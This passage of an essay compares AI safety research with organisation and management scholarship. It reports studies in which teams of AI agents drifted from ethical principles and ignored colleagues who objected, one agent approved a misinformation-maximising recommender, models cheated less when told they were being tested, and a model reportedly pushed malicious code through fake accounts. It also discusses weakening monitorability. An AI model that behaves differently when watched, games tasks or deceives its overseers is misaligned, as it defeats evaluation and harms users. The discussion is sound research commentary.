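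In ten of the tasks, the team was a consultancy. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client. Each task was based on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against. One client, for instance, was a regional bank that wanted to grow, a goal Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. A language model scored each proposal for business value and for "ethics", meaning how well the proposal followed Claude's constitution, the published principles Anthropic uses to train its models.

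In the other two, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents that approved each other's work. One job was a news recommender that had to choose the 50 articles with the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more. The ethics score fell as the share of misinformation rose. The other job was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. Here the ethics score fell with every missed case.

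The table shows the team's average score minus the single model's, on scales from 0 to 1, for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

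With Opus 4.1, teams got better business results and followed the principles less closely in all three settings. Refusals explain part of the ethics gap in the consultancy, because single models refused the job more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals shrank the gap by only about a fifth. Shen, Zhu and colleagues also had crowdworkers rather than ethicists rate 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams. The raters gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single models' 0.72, a somewhat smaller difference than the automatic scorer found.

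The agents' messages suggest how this happened. A manager divided the work, and constraints that the manager left out of an agent's instructions tended to be lost. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those that prepared financial projections or searched the web did not. When agents objected, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a colleague that had built a more balanced algorithm approved it without comment.

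Organisation scholars will recognise these failures, and Shen, Zhu and colleagues themselves mention information barriers in companies and the "diffusion of responsibility" that social psychologists study. But the study also contains evidence against the idea that organisation scholars could have warned safety researchers. Across 90 consultancies with different sizes, roles and lines of communication, structure had little effect on the gap. Simple forms of extra review, an obvious organisational remedy, did not close it. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, a change to the model rather than the organisation, nearly closed it in two of the three settings.

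The gap also varied by model. It was large for Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly absent for two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini's teams had trouble sending emails in the right format. Shen, Zhu and colleagues have changed "are" in their original title to "can be". Großmann cites the study to support the claim that alignment "does not compose", but concedes that neither this study nor similar ones showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

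The study therefore documents a drawback of testing models only one at a time. The claim that safety researchers would have avoided it by reading organisation theory remains unproven.

### Deployment and disputed values

In a broader argument about what alignment research leaves out, LaCroix divides the sources of misalignment into three: the written objective may differ from the real one, people may be unable to observe or check what the system does, and the people with a stake in it may want different things.

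Predictive policing involves all of them. Suppose the police want less crime and use a model that predicts where crime will occur from records of past arrests. Those records measure police activity better than they measure crime. Areas with many patrols produce many arrests, so the model recommends more patrols there. The residents see the effect most directly but have the least access to the developers. Testing the model on arrest records the developers had set aside would not reveal the problem, because those records have the same bias.

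Großmann cites a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues, which showed that the feedback can run out of control even if the police accurately record crime in the places they patrol, because they don't record crime elsewhere. Researchers can see this only by studying the system in use, which scholars of organisations and technology are trained to do.

LaCroix predicts that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. The contrasting example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has a narrow goal that few people dispute. The prediction is reasonable, but one well-chosen success is weak support for it. LaCroix presents the prediction as a structural claim, not a theorem.

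LaCroix also argues that AI cannot be aligned with "the values of humanity" at any useful level of detail, because there are effectively no specific preferences that everyone shares. That goes too far, since nearly everyone would want an AI to refuse to help poison a reservoir, and this is specific enough to train on. The argument is much stronger for policing, where a shopkeeper and a teenager on the same street may reasonably want different things.

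LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance as well as engineering, and accepts that technical work remains necessary. An institution could decide whose complaints about the patrols should count, but engineers would still have to make the model respond to them. LaCroix notes that some alignment researchers already model disagreement, for example by keeping several evaluators' judgements separate instead of averaging them, but argues that commercial pressure for a single consistent product works against such methods.

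### Good behaviour as evidence

Scholars outside machine learning often judge an AI system's alignment by its visible behaviour. Foster and Rawski inferred a model's priorities from its choices in invented scenarios. Ghasemaghaei considers a hiring assistant aligned if its recommendations match company policy. The IS trust experiments measured how people react to a system's description. None of these scholars claims that good behaviour proves good aims, but a test finding applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings.

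That assumption is getting riskier. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports a weakening in several of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent, commonly by having a second model read the agent's actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. A model that often suspects it is being tested may behave differently in real use, so a company that tries out a hiring assistant on sample applications may learn only how the assistant treats samples.

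In a small experiment reported in the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the findings as very tentative, and the comparison covers a single artificial task.

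Models that suspect a test do not always look better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. A model's guess about what the testers want may therefore matter more than whether it suspects a test.

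Even experts who see the same behaviour can disagree about its cause. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagreed on whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test. Anthropic's audit of the later Mythos 5.2 leaves a similar question open. In 43% of the transcripts, internal signs linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how those choices would have differed without that awareness.

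Agency theory already gives management scholars the concept they need, the distinction between a loyal manager and a well-paid one. Safety research adds evidence that a similar distinction applies to AI models, and ways to test for it. Researchers who run scenario experiments could copy peralice's method with little extra work by repeating some scenarios with and without a sentence about testing. They could also compare the results with records of real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and it explains where each falls short.

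The claim that the separation harms the other disciplines in this way still rests on argument. No study discussed here traces a mistaken finding in IS, HCI or management research to a model that recognised a test, and the small model that Foster and Rawski used was probably less able to recognise one than the latest models are.

Großmann warns against the opposite mistake of treating harm as proof of misalignment. A well-aligned system can cause harm by accident, and almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards. Großmann would judge a system against a standard set in advance, much as negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. This approach suits a system that is supposed to follow its developers' intentions, but not Social Judiciousness, the sense in which Jha and colleagues call a system misaligned because it worsens conditions in society.

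### The case for keeping the traditions apart

Some of the separation is useful. A safety researcher may ask how to make a model do what its developer intends, while an STS scholar asks why the developer's intention should count. The second question becomes more urgent as researchers make progress on the first. Ball and Hackemann, whom Großmann cites, argued in 2026 that alignment methods can also serve censorship and manipulation. Researchers who measured progress by how reliably a model obeys would have little reason to look for such uses. Critics who joined alignment teams might end up advising on which raters to hire instead of questioning the developer's aims.

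Independent discovery also has scientific value. Kerr studied people in organisations, and machine learning researchers noticed reward hacking in programs, which have no careers or salaries to protect. Because neither group was applying the other's theory, their findings together are stronger evidence that the problem comes from rewarding a measure, rather than from human vice or a quirk of software.

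A shared vocabulary can also make the two sides seem to agree when they do not. LaCroix borrows the principal-agent framework from economics and divides the principals into "shareholders" and "stakeholders". LaCroix's shareholders include regulators and end users, whereas in management research they are a company's owners. Foster and Rawski's profit-maximising firm gives shareholders all the weight and consumers none. A reader who applied LaCroix's definition of shareholders would think this firm looks after its users.

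These are reasons for scholars to keep their own questions and definitions, but not to ignore each other's findings. A sociologist who knows how reward hacking works can still ask who chose the reward, and that knowledge will probably improve the question.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The easiest remedy is for researchers to say what they want to align and with what. LaCroix would add for whom, how closely and at what cost. Shen, Zhu and colleagues show how this can improve a study. They define "misalignment" as departure from Claude's constitution and say that they did not measure ethics in any wider sense. This definition made a weakness in their comparison obvious, since OpenAI had not trained its models on Anthropic's principles. They therefore rescored those models against OpenAI's own published specification and again found a gap in only some scenarios. Naming a standard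 still cannot settle which one a system ought to meet.

Another remedy is to work on shared problems. The problem of incomplete contracts has spread furthest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield took it from economics and law, and it now appears in Kaltenpoth and Müller's advice to companies, in Stańczak and colleagues' proposals for language models, and in LaCroix's paper for an AI ethics conference. This is evidence that a well-chosen problem can cross disciplines, but there is not yet evidence that AI systems behave better as a result. Stańczak and colleagues, whose team includes Hadfield, deliberately leave the technical details to later research.

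Teams of AI agents could be a better shared problem because researchers can run experiments on them. Grote and colleagues predict that outcomes improve when the same party has both control and accountability. In the software tasks, a reviewing agent could reject another agent's work but usually approved it. A management scholar and a safety researcher could let some reviewing agents stop the whole project, score those agents on the finished product, and measure whether fewer false stories reached readers. The score would have to include the share of false stories, or the experiment would repeat the folly Kerr described, of rewarding one thing while hoping for another.

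Joint venues are the hardest remedy to judge. Turnout at the HCI group's meetings at CHI and ICLR shows interest, but not whether anyone later read or worked differently. AIES published Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as early as 2019, yet most co-authorship ties up to 2025 stayed within safety or within ethics. This does not prove that joint venues fail, because there might have been even fewer ties between the two fields without them. A fairer test would take the papers that a workshop narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, and compare how often their authors later cited or wrote with people from the other fields. Workshop organisers already have the submission lists needed for this.
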